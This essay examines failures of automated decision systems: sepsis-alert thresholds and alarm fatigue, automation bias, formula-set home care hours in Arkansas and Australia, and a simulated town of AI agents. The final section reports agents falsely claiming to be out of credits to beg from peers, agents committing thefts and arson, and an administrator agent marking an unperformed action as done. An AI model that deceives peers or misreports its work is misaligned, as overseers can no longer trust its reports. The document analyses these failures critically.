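Suppose a false alarm takes up 15 minutes of a nurse's time, and the hospital would spend up to 285 minutes to avoid missing one case. The software should then send an alert when a patient's risk is above 15/(15 + 285), or 5%. For a patient with a 10% risk, the expected loss is 13.5 minutes with an alert and 28.5 without one, so the software should send the alert even though nine in ten such alerts will be false. Low precision can therefore be sensible when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A threshold of 6%, like Michigan's, implies that one miss is about as bad as 16 false alarms.

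The rule works only if the score is a real probability. In the 2021 study, the first version's scores didn't match the actual risks, and Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 on the second version doesn't mean a 60% risk. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch the same share of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copies its neighbour's threshold may therefore get a very different balance between missed cases and false alarms.

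### How alarm fatigue leads to silence

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to all alarms after hearing many false ones. MedCity News reports that Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco, told a podcast about a patient with severe lung disease, breathlessness and a fast heart rate. Two or three times a day, the software warned that this patient might have sepsis. Habib thought the warnings distressed nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

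Fatigue makes each false alarm more harmful, because staff become a little more likely to dismiss the next real alert. If the hospital in the example counts this harm as an extra 45 minutes per false alarm, *F* rises from 15 to 60 and the threshold from 5% to 17%. The software should then no longer alert staff to the patient with a 10% risk. Raising the threshold is not a mistake, but more patients with sepsis will go without a warning. Uber's engineers had a similar worry about false alarms when they delayed their car's emergency braking.

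Designers may also raise the threshold too far, because false alarms interrupt nurses, who can complain about them, while misses are much harder to notice. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many of them, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The pause may have been right for overworked wards, but it also stopped alerts for patients who did have sepsis.

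A gentler remedy is to mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones were still false. Tuttle and colleagues warn that muting can hide useful alerts, because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay. If one of them triggers an alert at eight in the morning and staff find nothing, an eight-hour mute hides any warning until four in the afternoon. When the researchers simulated this, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They tested the version without local training, so a hospital that has retrained the model may see a smaller drop.

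Epic argues that its tool produces fewer needless alerts than the alternatives. The company's own analysis, reported in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, found that the model alerted for 27% fewer patients than SIRS, an older checklist of symptoms. The model may still alert too often. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an opinion article by Mirugwe (2026), claims that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. The figure is second-hand, and some staff may have acted on an alert without acknowledging it on screen.

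### Why people miss what the machine misses

The harm from a missed alert also depends on what staff do without one. If nurses will notice 60% of the unflagged cases anyway, the expected harm is only 40% as large. In the example, *M* falls from 285 to 114, and with *F* at 15 the alert threshold rises from 5% to about 12%. Designers who trust the staff to notice sepsis therefore have a reason to make the software alert less often, even though the staff may be relying on the software to catch it.

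In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick examined this kind of reliance. They had 80 student volunteers use a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment.

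The students kept a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever they passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events, and the aid announced 94 of them and missed the other six. The researchers had told the students in the aided group that the aid could miss events and that the map and gauges were always right.

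Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. (Elsewhere, Skitka says the aided group responded to 65% of them, which doesn't match the average.) Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain the difference, since the aided students thought it announced only 81% of events. Those who said it let them offload responsibility tended to miss more.

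The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Its prompts helped them more than its misses hurt them, though that depended on the aid missing only 6% of events.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka looked for ways to reduce these omissions. Some students worked in pairs, some had training about the problem, and some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. None of these measures significantly reduced the number of events students missed when the aid didn't flag them, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The experiment had only 96 crews across all its conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The training did make students less likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions. Perhaps it is easier to remember to check an instruction on the screen than to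 look for a problem that nobody has mentioned.

Students in a laboratory have less at stake than nurses, but experience doesn't seem to protect people from such omissions. Later research by Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more prone to them. In experiments with radiologists, wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of experience, though following a wrong suggestion is a different error from missing a problem the software didn't flag.

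Other evidence points to a net benefit. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026), a position paper about AI assistants in laboratories, cites clinical studies in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is compatible with Skitka's results, because total errors can fall even if people miss more of the cases the software doesn't flag. Radpour argues that an imperfect assistant adds safety if its errors differ from people's. For example, if a person misses 20% of hazards and an assistant independently misses 30%, only 6% are missed by both.

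The calculation assumes that people remain as alert as before. Suppose instead that the assistant misses a share *m* of hazards, and that people act on every warning it gives and notice a share *h* of the hazards it misses. Together they miss *m*(1 − *h*) of all hazards. Compare this with a person who misses 20% alone. If *m* is 30%, the person does better with the assistant as long as *h* is above one third, so they can become much less watchful and still benefit. If *m* is 67%, as with Epic's first version, *h* must be above 70%, so the person has to stay nearly as watchful as before or the assistant makes things worse.

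The first Epic model also fits Radpour's condition about different errors poorly, because a model that learned from clinicians' suspicions will tend to miss the same patients that clinicians miss.

### Whether the missed alerts harmed anyone

Staff can still catch sepsis when the model doesn't. In the Michigan study, they gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed. Per 1,000 stays, that leaves about 18 patients whom the model missed and staff treated late or not at all. The study doesn't show how many of these patients staff would have treated sooner if the hospital had never installed the model. The number could be substantial if staff were relying on the model, or zero if they ignored it.

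To find out whether the tool prevents deaths, researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without it, ideally by switching it on in randomly chosen wards and counting deaths. The evidence for the Epic model is much weaker. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% once staff began receiving alerts. They point out that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. Wong and colleagues did not design their 2026 study to measure deaths.

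The newer evaluations also can't count every case the model missed. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from the cultures and antibiotics that doctors ordered, so if the model never flagged a patient's sepsis and the staff never suspected it, that patient would appear in their data as not having sepsis.

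## Home care hours set by formula in Arkansas and Australia

A care system that runs without errors can still harm people if its rules grant them too little care. In 2016 the US state of Arkansas began using a formula to decide how many hours of home care disabled people got each week. Many lost help they needed to get out of bed, eat and use the toilet. Australia has set older people's home care budgets by formula since November 2025, and the trained assessors who interview them cannot change the result even when they think it is wrong.

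### How Arkansas took the decision away from nurses

Arkansas pays for home care through Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. For about 17 years, nurses decided how many hours each person needed, commonly up to 56 a week, according to a case digest by the legal research service Midpage (2017). In January 2016 the state merged two older programmes into ARChoices and began using a method called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information* says that federal officials approved ARChoices on the understanding that an objective tool would allocate the hours.

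Under the new method, an assessor asked each person a standard set of questions, such as whether they needed help eating or using the bathroom. Software used the answers to sort people into groups, and everyone in a group received the same number of hours. Nurses no longer had discretion to add hours.

The programme served about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the fight for care* reports that nearly half of the participants lost hours. The rest therefore kept their hours or gained some, so the formula redistributed care as well as cutting it.

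*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands. A nurse had granted her 56 hours of care a week, and the formula reduced this to 32. Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, sued the state in federal court after it reduced their care, according to an order by the judge in their case, D.P. Marshall Jr.

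Ledgerwood and six other people sued in a state court in January 2017. They had been receiving between 40 and 56 hours of care a week and lost an average of 43%. Their lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas wrote in *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017) that clients sat in their own waste, went without meals, risked falls and stayed shut in. They also wrote that the clients' medical conditions had not improved. The lawyers were arguing a case, but the numbers make their account believable. A person with 32 hours a week has a helper for about four and a half hours a day, so someone who cannot reach the toilet alone has no help for the other nineteen and a half.

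### Errors that came out in court

Some of the cuts resulted from errors in how the software implemented the formula. During the litigation, advocates discovered that the software vendor had failed to account properly for certain conditions (The Markup, 2020). According to Lecher, the vendor had used a version of the formula that ignored diabetes problems and had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours.

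These were reliability failures, because the software departed from the formula that the state meant to use. When the software put someone in the wrong group, that person still received a plausible number of hours, so officials saw nothing wrong. The claimants knew that they had too little help but could not see the calculation until a lawsuit exposed it.

### What the courts decided

The courts ruled on how Arkansas had introduced the formula but did not decide whether it granted enough care. The state lost the federal case because it had not given people proper notice of the cuts. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in favour of the seven claimants, whom the lower court had found likely to win (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017).

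On 14 May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the formula because officials had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it. The state wrote an emergency rule allowing the formula, and a committee of legislators approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt for "willful defiance". The Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt ruling by five votes to two, finding that the emergency rule complied with his order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state could therefore keep using the formula even though the claimants had won their case.

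The state could not easily have gone back to having nurses set hours either. In an email filed in court, a federal Medicaid official wrote that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette).

A duty to give notice still has some value for people who depend on care. If Arkansas had published the method and invited objections in 2015, doctors and claimants could have tested it on real cases before anyone lost any hours of care.

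### How the Australian tool sets a budget

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for services such as personal care, cleaning and meals. An assessor interviews the older person and enters answers about mobility, cognition and daily life into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm scores the answers and assigns the person to one of eight funding levels, as Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* explains. A second algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue.

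The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, describes three layers in the funding calculation. The first covers what the person can do, the second covers how well their needs are already met, and the third covers "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support.

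The legal rules set out the first two layers but omit the third layer's regression equations, which are formulas fitted to data that estimate how much each factor adds. One official argued in an internal email that outside experts could still examine the algorithm, since it was "not a black box model". The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later called it a black box. The official was right that the calculation is simple enough to check, but an older person can't check it without the equations.

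The department built the algorithm on about 22,000 assessments from a three-month trial in 2023. It hired the consultants Taylor Fry to review the trial data. Their opinion was narrower than later official statements suggest. They mainly considered whether the data could support a classification that would run alongside human funding decisions. They said it would be prudent to run any such system for a while before it affected funding. Their review did not cover whether it could replace the human decision-maker. They also found that the scales for incontinence and depression were each included in fewer than 3% of assessments (at most about 660), probably because few people met the criteria for them.

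The best test of such a tool would compare the support levels it assigns with the care people turn out to need and how well they do with that care. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, there is no public evidence that anyone has done this, and experts instead estimated the right level from the answers.

### How one answer changes the hours

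The example below uses the real budgets for levels 4 and 5, from Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, but its scoring system is invented and much simpler than the real one. An assessor scores five daily tasks from 0 (no help needed) to 4 (fully dependent). A total of 9 to 11 points places a person in level 4, and 12 to 14 points in level 5. The assumed price of care is $100 an hour.

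| | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Getting out of bed | 3 | 3 |
| Washing | 3 | 3 |
| Using the toilet | 3 | 2 |
| Dressing | 2 | 2 |
| Eating | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 11 |
| Level | 5 | 4 |
| Budget per year | $39,697 | $29,696 |
| Hours of care per week | 7.6 | 5.7 |

One assessor watched a woman struggle to stand up from the toilet and recorded that she needed someone to lift her. Another visited her on a better day and recorded that she needed someone standing by. The change in this one answer cut her care by a quarter, or $10,001 a year. If her total score had instead fallen from 14 to 13, she would have lost nothing.

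Small scoring errors therefore greatly affect some people while leaving others' hours unchanged. Suppose one assessment in five comes out a point too low, and people are spread evenly over the three totals in each level. A third of those scored too low would then fall to the level below, or one in 15 of everyone assessed. A nurse with discretion could have granted the woman 7 hours and reviewed the decision in a month.

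### How assessors lost the override

Under official guidance from May 2025, assessors could accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site. But officials told a Senate hearing that the decision to remove this power dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*), so the guidance was about a year out of date when it appeared.

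The department told assessment organisations of the change on the eve of the launch. Assessors may depart from the tool's result only to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a move into residential care. If they recommend ongoing help at home, they must accept the level the tool produces. In its briefing notes, the department answers a question about whether the algorithm considers hardship by listing the three layers, with no mention of hardship in any of them.

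Officials seem to have been unsure who was making the decisions. According to internal notes from October 2025, assessment staff would make them in practice, but the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025), published the next month, describes them as automated. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that the department had set up legal rules without understanding important parts of them, and might still not understand them (Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*).

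Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool and now receives care under the programme, said its final form differed sharply from the flexible design the group had intended (HelloCare (2026)). The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports the department's argument that wrong results come from what assessors enter. That must be true of some cases, since the woman in the example lost her hours through one doubtful answer. But assessor error can't explain cases where correct answers produce the wrong level, and assessors have no way to correct the level in those cases.

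### What changed in 2026

The Ombudsman opened an investigation in April. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, asked him to examine the algorithm itself as well as the complaints (*Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm*, 2026). In June the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool, but the review did not cover human oversight (Egan, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, 2026).

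The department also began letting assessors correct answers after an assessment, which an expert called a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. This helps when someone has ticked the wrong box, but it may also tempt an assessor who disagrees with a level to change honest answers until the algorithm gives a better one. That would spoil the data the department says it will use to refine the algorithm.

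In July the Australian government promised that assessors could refer wrong decisions to the department. It published some of the calculation rules on 6 October and announced another review route on 16 October (SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*). A route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

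Anderson reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and recommended changing the law so that assessors could override the algorithm. He doubted that the referral procedure announced in July was enough. He also found that the trials and consultations the department had cited concerned earlier versions of the tool (UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*). A month later a Senate committee also recommended an override (Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026)).

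The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, had already proposed a bill to restore assessors' authority. An online petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has passed such a bill and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. The government has promised an independent review of how assessments work, to be released in the first half of 2027.

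### The case for a formula

The main argument for a formula is consistency. Two nurses may grant different hours to the same person, and a claimant who is articulate or has a persistent daughter may do better than one without these advantages. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reported that Australia's aged care minister, Sam Rae, stressed the word "consistency" when he defended the tool in parliament. According to the department's briefing notes, people with similar characteristics and needs receive the same funding.

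A formula guarantees only that the same answers give the same result. Two assessors can still record different answers for one person, and people with the same answers can have different needs. Consistency is also worth less if the result is wrong. Suppose that three people with the same illness each need 40 hours of care a week. Nurses grant them 34, 40 and 46 hours, while a formula that doesn't account for the illness grants each of them 32. The formula is more consistent, but it leaves the three people 24 hours short in total, whereas the nurses leave one person 6 hours short. An accurate formula would do better than the nurses, so the case for using one depends on evidence of accuracy, and neither government has published much.

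The second argument is that if the budget is fixed, every hour granted to one person is an hour someone else doesn't get. Overrides would mostly raise levels, because few people complain of too much care, so total spending would gradually rise.

A rough estimate suggests that Australia could afford some overrides. The average gap between neighbouring levels is about $9,600 a year. More than 390,000 people had ongoing packages at the end of June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Raising one in 20 of them by a level would cost about $190 million a year. An opposing MP, Rebekha Sharkie, told parliament that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year. Rae blamed the underspending on providers who could not expand fast enough. If he is right, some of the extra money would also go unspent, because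 a shortage of workers would limit care whatever formula the government used.

Brant Fries, the University of Michigan public health professor who designed the Arkansas formula, was more cautious than either government. He told Lecher that he recommends letting people on older programmes keep their care, or at least adjusting it gradually, though he found it strange to argue that people must be able to understand how such a system reached its result (University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*). Following his recommendation would have cost Arkansas some money for a few years, but it would have left time to find the coding errors before anyone lost care because of them.

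### Coding errors, missing factors and budget limits

A letter granting too few hours looks the same whether the cause is a coding error, a missing factor or a tight budget.

A coding error makes the software depart from the formula, as happened with cerebral palsy in Arkansas. An auditor can find such an error by working out some cases by hand and comparing the results with the software's, and a programmer can then fix it without changing the policy. The auditor needs the complete formula to do this, which is a practical reason for publishing the equations.

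A missing factor is a need that the formula leaves out. The software follows the formula, but the person still gets too little care. This is a specification failure, as in Spain, where the rules never required wind and solar plants to control voltage. In Australia, one missing factor may be how fast people decline. SocialMag describes a complaint to the Ombudsman about a woman with a progressive neurological disease, for whom the system set a wait of ten to eleven months. If the form records only what she can do today, she gets the same result as someone with the same abilities whose condition is stable, and by the time her care starts she may need far more than the level the tool assigned. The compounding factors could include some allowance for decline, but the published accounts of the tool don't mention one.

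A budget limit is a decision to pay for less care than people need. If legislators will fund only 32 hours for people who need 56, a formula that grants 32 is working correctly. Voters may oppose that decision or may prefer to spend the money on something else, but they can debate it only if they know someone made it. A formula makes the decision easy to miss because the funding level looks like a measurement of need.

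Peter Willcocks, a consumer representative on the Australian tool's advisory panel, argued that the government designed the tool to reduce spending, according to HelloCare. The Hindustan Times says the algorithm may set systematically lower levels than experts would. That would be consistent with Willcocks's argument, but a factor missing from the algorithm could have the same effect. Governments could settle such disputes by publishing both the hours an assessor thinks each person needs and the hours the state will pay for.

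### Appeals as a way to find errors

An older Australian who disagrees with their level has 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. Liao, writing for Aged Care Guide, reports 989 requests for review, compared with 170 the year before. This nearly sixfold rise suggests a problem but doesn't show how large it is, because some of the increase may come from press coverage or from people learning a new system.

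Appeals reveal only some of the errors. A claimant has to realise that their care level is wrong, guess why, and write a letter while ill. People with dementia who live alone probably have the greatest need for care and are the least likely to appeal. People whose level is too high have no reason to appeal, so appeals can't show whether the formula sets levels too low on average or is just imprecise.

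Suppose the formula sets the level too low for 1,000 people with the same disease, and 5% of them appeal. If the department corrects each case separately, only those 50 people get more care. If someone sorts the appeals by diagnosis and notices the pattern, the department can change the formula to help all 1,000. Tech Policy Press notes that in practice the algorithm does not change when individuals win. The Ombudsman criticised the Australian department for using complaints too little to detect faults. Staff at Optus's call centre made the same mistake when they treated each report of a failed emergency call as one customer's problem.

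Overrides would reveal the formula's mistakes better than appeals, because the assessor has met the person and knows what the tool recommended. The Australian software already prompts assessors for a reason whenever they override a result, and a few hundred of these reasons would show which needs the formula misses. The department monitors overrides, but its notes describe this as a way to manage organisations whose use of them goes beyond the guidance.

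Even without a change in the law, the department could ask assessors to record the level they would have chosen. Comparing their choices with the formula's results across thousands of cases would show where the two differ, much as TCS found the failed emergency calls in the United States by comparing two counts. A gap for one disease would be a reason to check how the formula treats it, but wouldn't prove that the formula is at fault, because assessors can be wrong too.

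### Why the harm is hard to count

When a formula sets too few care hours, the harm is harder to record than a failed telephone call. It is spread over months of missed washes, skipped meals and risky trips to the bathroom, and much of it happens when the person is alone. If a woman falls and breaks her hip, the hospital records the fall but has no reason to record that her morning care visits had stopped.

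Measuring the harm also requires a baseline. The 43% loss in Arkansas is relative to the hours nurses had awarded. If the nurses had awarded more hours than people needed, the loss of necessary care was smaller. It could also have been larger, because nurses could grant at most 56 hours and some of the seven may have needed more.

Head Topics reports that more than 6,400 older Australians died while waiting for Support at Home funding, and that over 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June. If the deaths occurred over one year, they equal about 6% of the number waiting, which is not obviously high for people old and frail enough to need care at home. Many would have died even with full care. The death count also covers delays from every cause, including a shortage of packages, so it is weak evidence about the effects of the formula that sets care levels.

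The Ombudsman did not measure whether the algorithm's results were clinically right, and recommended that independent experts do so. They could compare people who score just below the cut-off between two levels with people who score just above it, since both groups have almost the same needs but those below get much smaller budgets. If 12 in 100 of those just below the cut-off went to hospital after a fall in the following year, compared with 9 in 100 of those just above it, the lower budget would probably account for most of the difference. The experts would need the department's scores and the hospitals' admission records. This comparison would miss any harm that affects both groups equally, such as harm from the formula ignoring a disease at every level.

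## AI agents left to run a simulated town

In spring 2026 the New York company Emergence AI left groups of ten AI agents to live in simulated towns for 15 days. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly uses a language model to choose an action, taking into account the result of the previous one. In one town the agents committed almost no crimes, but all ten died within a week because they didn't do what was necessary to survive.

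The software at Optus, in Uber's car and in Arkansas followed rules that people had written, so investigators could find the rule that led to each failure to act. Nobody writes a rule for each choice a language model makes, so it is harder to find out why a model did nothing.

### What an agent had to do to stay alive

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes a town with more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall, with New York's weather and live news. Each agent had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools, which are commands for actions such as walking, sending a message or voting. An agent could act only by using a tool, and the platform discarded anything else the agent wrote.

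Each agent's energy drained constantly, and agents who ran out died. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. According to *What No Benchmark Can Measure*, an article on the first results, agents could recharge at home or in cafés and died only after more than 48 hours without energy. To earn credits, agents had to pitch their recent achievements at a place called Victory Arch, with a link to the work as proof, and their peers voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also ask each other for credits or steal them.

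To survive, agents therefore had to notice when their energy was low, go home and recharge. They also had to complete a longer routine of producing some work, going to Victory Arch when pitches were due, and winning votes there before their credits ran out.

At every turn, each agent saw its energy as a percentage, with a warning that it would die at zero and an emergency message if the level became critical. Agents were also told, in a section of their instructions headed "bias toward action", that passive agents lost energy faster, and under the town's constitution non-participation was a breach of civic duty. Letting its energy run out when it had credits was therefore a reliability failure on an agent's part. However, no agent was given the job of keeping the others alive.

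### Which towns survived

Four of the five towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four. The crime counts in the table cover punches, thefts and arson, and come from Emergence AI's web summary, *Emergence World*. The other figures are from Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Share of tools that at least three agents used | Public posts |
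|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 73% | 249 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 77% | 281 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 56% | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 21% | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 82% | 360 |

Most of the agents in the Grok town probably died because they ran out of energy. Under the town's rules, a punch could not kill anyone directly. Agents died only by running out of energy or through a vote to remove them, and the Grok agents passed few proposals before the end. Gemini's agents were about as violent, at roughly 4.6 crimes per agent per day, and all survived. The Grok agents lived for at most about 40 agent-days in total, which also gives a rate of about 4.6. Violence may still have contributed, since thieves took credits that their victims needed for recharging.

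One Grok agent, called Mira, told the others that its energy was at 0%, that it was dying and that it needed one credit. It had about 15 credits at the time, but it spent its turns begging and never recharged. Akkil and colleagues class this as deception, because Mira could have paid for its own recharge. It is also the best-documented failure to act in the study.

### What the GPT-5-mini agents left undone

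Emergence AI says agents in the GPT-5-mini town died because they "failed to take actions related to survival". Akkil and colleagues print excerpts from the action records of the Claude, Grok and mixed towns but not from this one, so any account of what happened there has to rely on totals.

The totals show that little happened in the town. The agents filed some proposals at the town hall, but nobody voted on them. At least three agents visited fewer than a quarter of the buildings, and at least three used only 25 of the 117 tools that the researchers counted. The agents seem to have declared one relationship out of a possible 90. Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc, incendiază orașe* reports that they talked at length about cooperating and then did very little. That would fit the totals, but Akkil and colleagues don't report it.

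The agents may have failed at the short routine or the long one. Suppose that a full charge lasts *h* days, that an agent recharges *c* times, each time just as its energy runs out, and that it then survives for two days on empty. It lives for

$$L = h(c + 1) + 2 \text{ days}$$

The researchers don't publish *h*. If it is 1.25, an agent that never recharges dies on the fourth day, about when the Grok town ended, and one that recharges three times dies after seven days. Agents in several towns begged for a single credit, which suggests that one credit paid for one recharge, so the three starting credits would have kept an agent alive for a week. To live for 15 days, an agent would need ten recharges, so it would have to earn at least seven more credits.

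The formula proves nothing about what happened, because *h* was chosen to fit the seven days. But the GPT-5-mini agents outlived the Grok agents by up to three days, so some GPT-5-mini agents must have recharged at least once, unless violence drained the Grok agents' energy. It is therefore more likely that the GPT-5-mini agents recharged until their credits ran out and failed to earn more. Their failure to vote on proposals makes this more plausible, because grants also depended on votes. If nobody votes for a pitch, all ten agents can run out of credits even if some of them do good work.

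They may instead have died with unspent credits, as Mira apparently did in the Grok town. Each agent's credit balance at death would show whether they did, but Akkil and colleagues leave the two extinct towns out of their economic figures.

It is unclear how active the agents in the GPT-5-mini town were. Akkil and colleagues report that violations made up 0.4% of all actions there. If that rate counts only the two crimes, the agents took about 500 actions in total, or seven per agent per day. Kade, an agent in the Claude town, took 1,826 actions in 15 days, or about 120 a day. But the rate may also count threats, as it does in the mixed town. A separate automated search flagged 23 possible violations in the GPT-5-mini town, and if the rate counts all of these, the agents took nearly 6,000 actions, or about 80 per agent per day. The problem would need a different fix depending on whether the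 agents had nearly stopped acting, as the lower total suggests, or were busy with the wrong things, as the higher total suggests.

Because the platform discards any text that isn't a command, an agent could stop without intending to. A model trained as a chatbot might write that it is going home to recharge but never issue the command, and the agent would stay where it was. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would be easy to check in the action records.

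### Counting crimes and overlooking deaths

The headline of Angelo's (2026) Fortune article on the experiment called Claude the safest model and mentioned the crimes Grok committed before its extinction. Akkil and colleagues also measure safety and public order by the number of crimes, and treat a low number under pressure as a sign that a model respects rules. By that measure, the GPT-5-mini town is the second safest of the five. People show *omission bias* when they judge harm caused by inaction less severely than equal harm caused by action, and a safety score that counts only punches, thefts and fires has the same bias.

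The researchers warn against ranking the towns on any one indicator and report survival separately, but their label for the GPT-5-mini town is wrong by their own definitions. They call it "dysfunction", which they define as a town whose population is intact, even though all its agents died. A town that loses more than half its agents before the end should count as a "collapse". They add that crime typically rises before a collapse, which may be why they didn't recognize one in a town that died out with little crime.

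Lost time would be a fairer measure. Ten agents living for 15 days make 150 agent-days. The Claude and Gemini towns lost none of these, the GPT-5-mini town lost at least 80, and the Grok town lost about 110. The two extinct towns are close together on this measure, which doesn't depend on whether the agents were polite to each other.

### False pleas for help

The Claude town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious messages against the record of every agent's credits. They found 18 messages in which an agent in this town claimed to be out of credits or about to shut down while it still had credits. These messages came from only a few episodes, because one agent would send the same plea to several others.

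An agent's plea for a credit alerts its neighbours that it needs help, and false pleas can cause alarm fatigue, as false sepsis alerts do among nurses. Nobody in the Claude town died because of this. The agents could have avoided the problem by checking each other's exact balances, but the platform showed them only a rough bracket.

On their first day the Claude agents also passed an "inaction tax", which took credits from stagnant agents and gave them to others. Such a tax gives agents that can work a reason to do so, but it also takes credits that an agent stopped by a fault needs to recharge. A city would face the same trade-off if it fined a pumping contractor for every hour of low pressure and the contractor could then no longer afford the repair. Akkil and colleagues don't report whether the agents ever collected the tax.

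### The mixed town's missing replacement

The mixed town had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. If each agent had fared as its model did in a single-model town, the five Claude and Gemini agents would have survived. Only three agents did. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mixed population may avoid both the best and the worst outcomes, but one town with fewer survivors than its mix of models would predict is poor evidence for that. At least one death resulted from a vote rather than a lack of energy. An agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, presumably in this town, since all ten agents in the Gemini town survived.

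Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. By then, seven of the ten agents had died, according to Emergence AI's summary. Their deaths are a simpler explanation for the levelling off than the possibility raised by Akkil and colleagues that the agents had developed some restraint.

The surviving agents passed a proposal to create a new agent, Lux, to replace those that had died. The Town Hall Administrator, a separate AI agent that carries out the town's decisions, marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The others spent several days preparing for its arrival, with a welcome protocol and an open letter to the newcomer. This silent failure was especially awkward because the system had recorded the omitted action as done. Anyone checking the list of proposals would have found nothing wrong and would have had to look at the list of residents to see that Lux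 was missing.

### Why nobody stepped in

The researchers wanted to see what the agents would do, so they did not intervene. Four other AI agents worked behind the scenes on the platform, handling proposals, a newspaper, and reviews of blogs and code. They responded only to set events, such as a new proposal or the end of a day. A resident running out of energy did not trigger them, so they had less to do when a town fell silent.

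The only remaining safeguard was that agents could give credits to their neighbours. In the Claude town, they gave away an average of 0.8 credits per agent per day. In the GPT-5-mini town, all ten agents ran on the same model, so they may well have neglected the same task together, much as Waymo's cars stopped in the same blackout.

Emergence AI argues that people who monitor such systems may step in too late, because a society of agents reaches a tipping point and then collapses at once. That may be true of feuds, but energy drains gradually, and the platform tracked it for every agent. An agent died 48 hours after its energy ran out, so a person who checked all ten agents' energy levels once a day would have had about two chances to save each one. Akkil and colleagues suggest watching the first week for signs of where a town is heading. For both towns that died out, the end of that week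 would have been too late to step in, unless someone had checked the energy levels in the first few days.

The company's preferred remedy is software that checks every action against proven rules and blocks the forbidden ones. Akkil and colleagues call such a check an affordance gate. It would stop an agent that tried to burn down the library, but it cannot make an agent act when it fails to. The GPT-5-mini agents would still have died on the same day with perfect gates on every tool, although the gates would have prevented two crimes.

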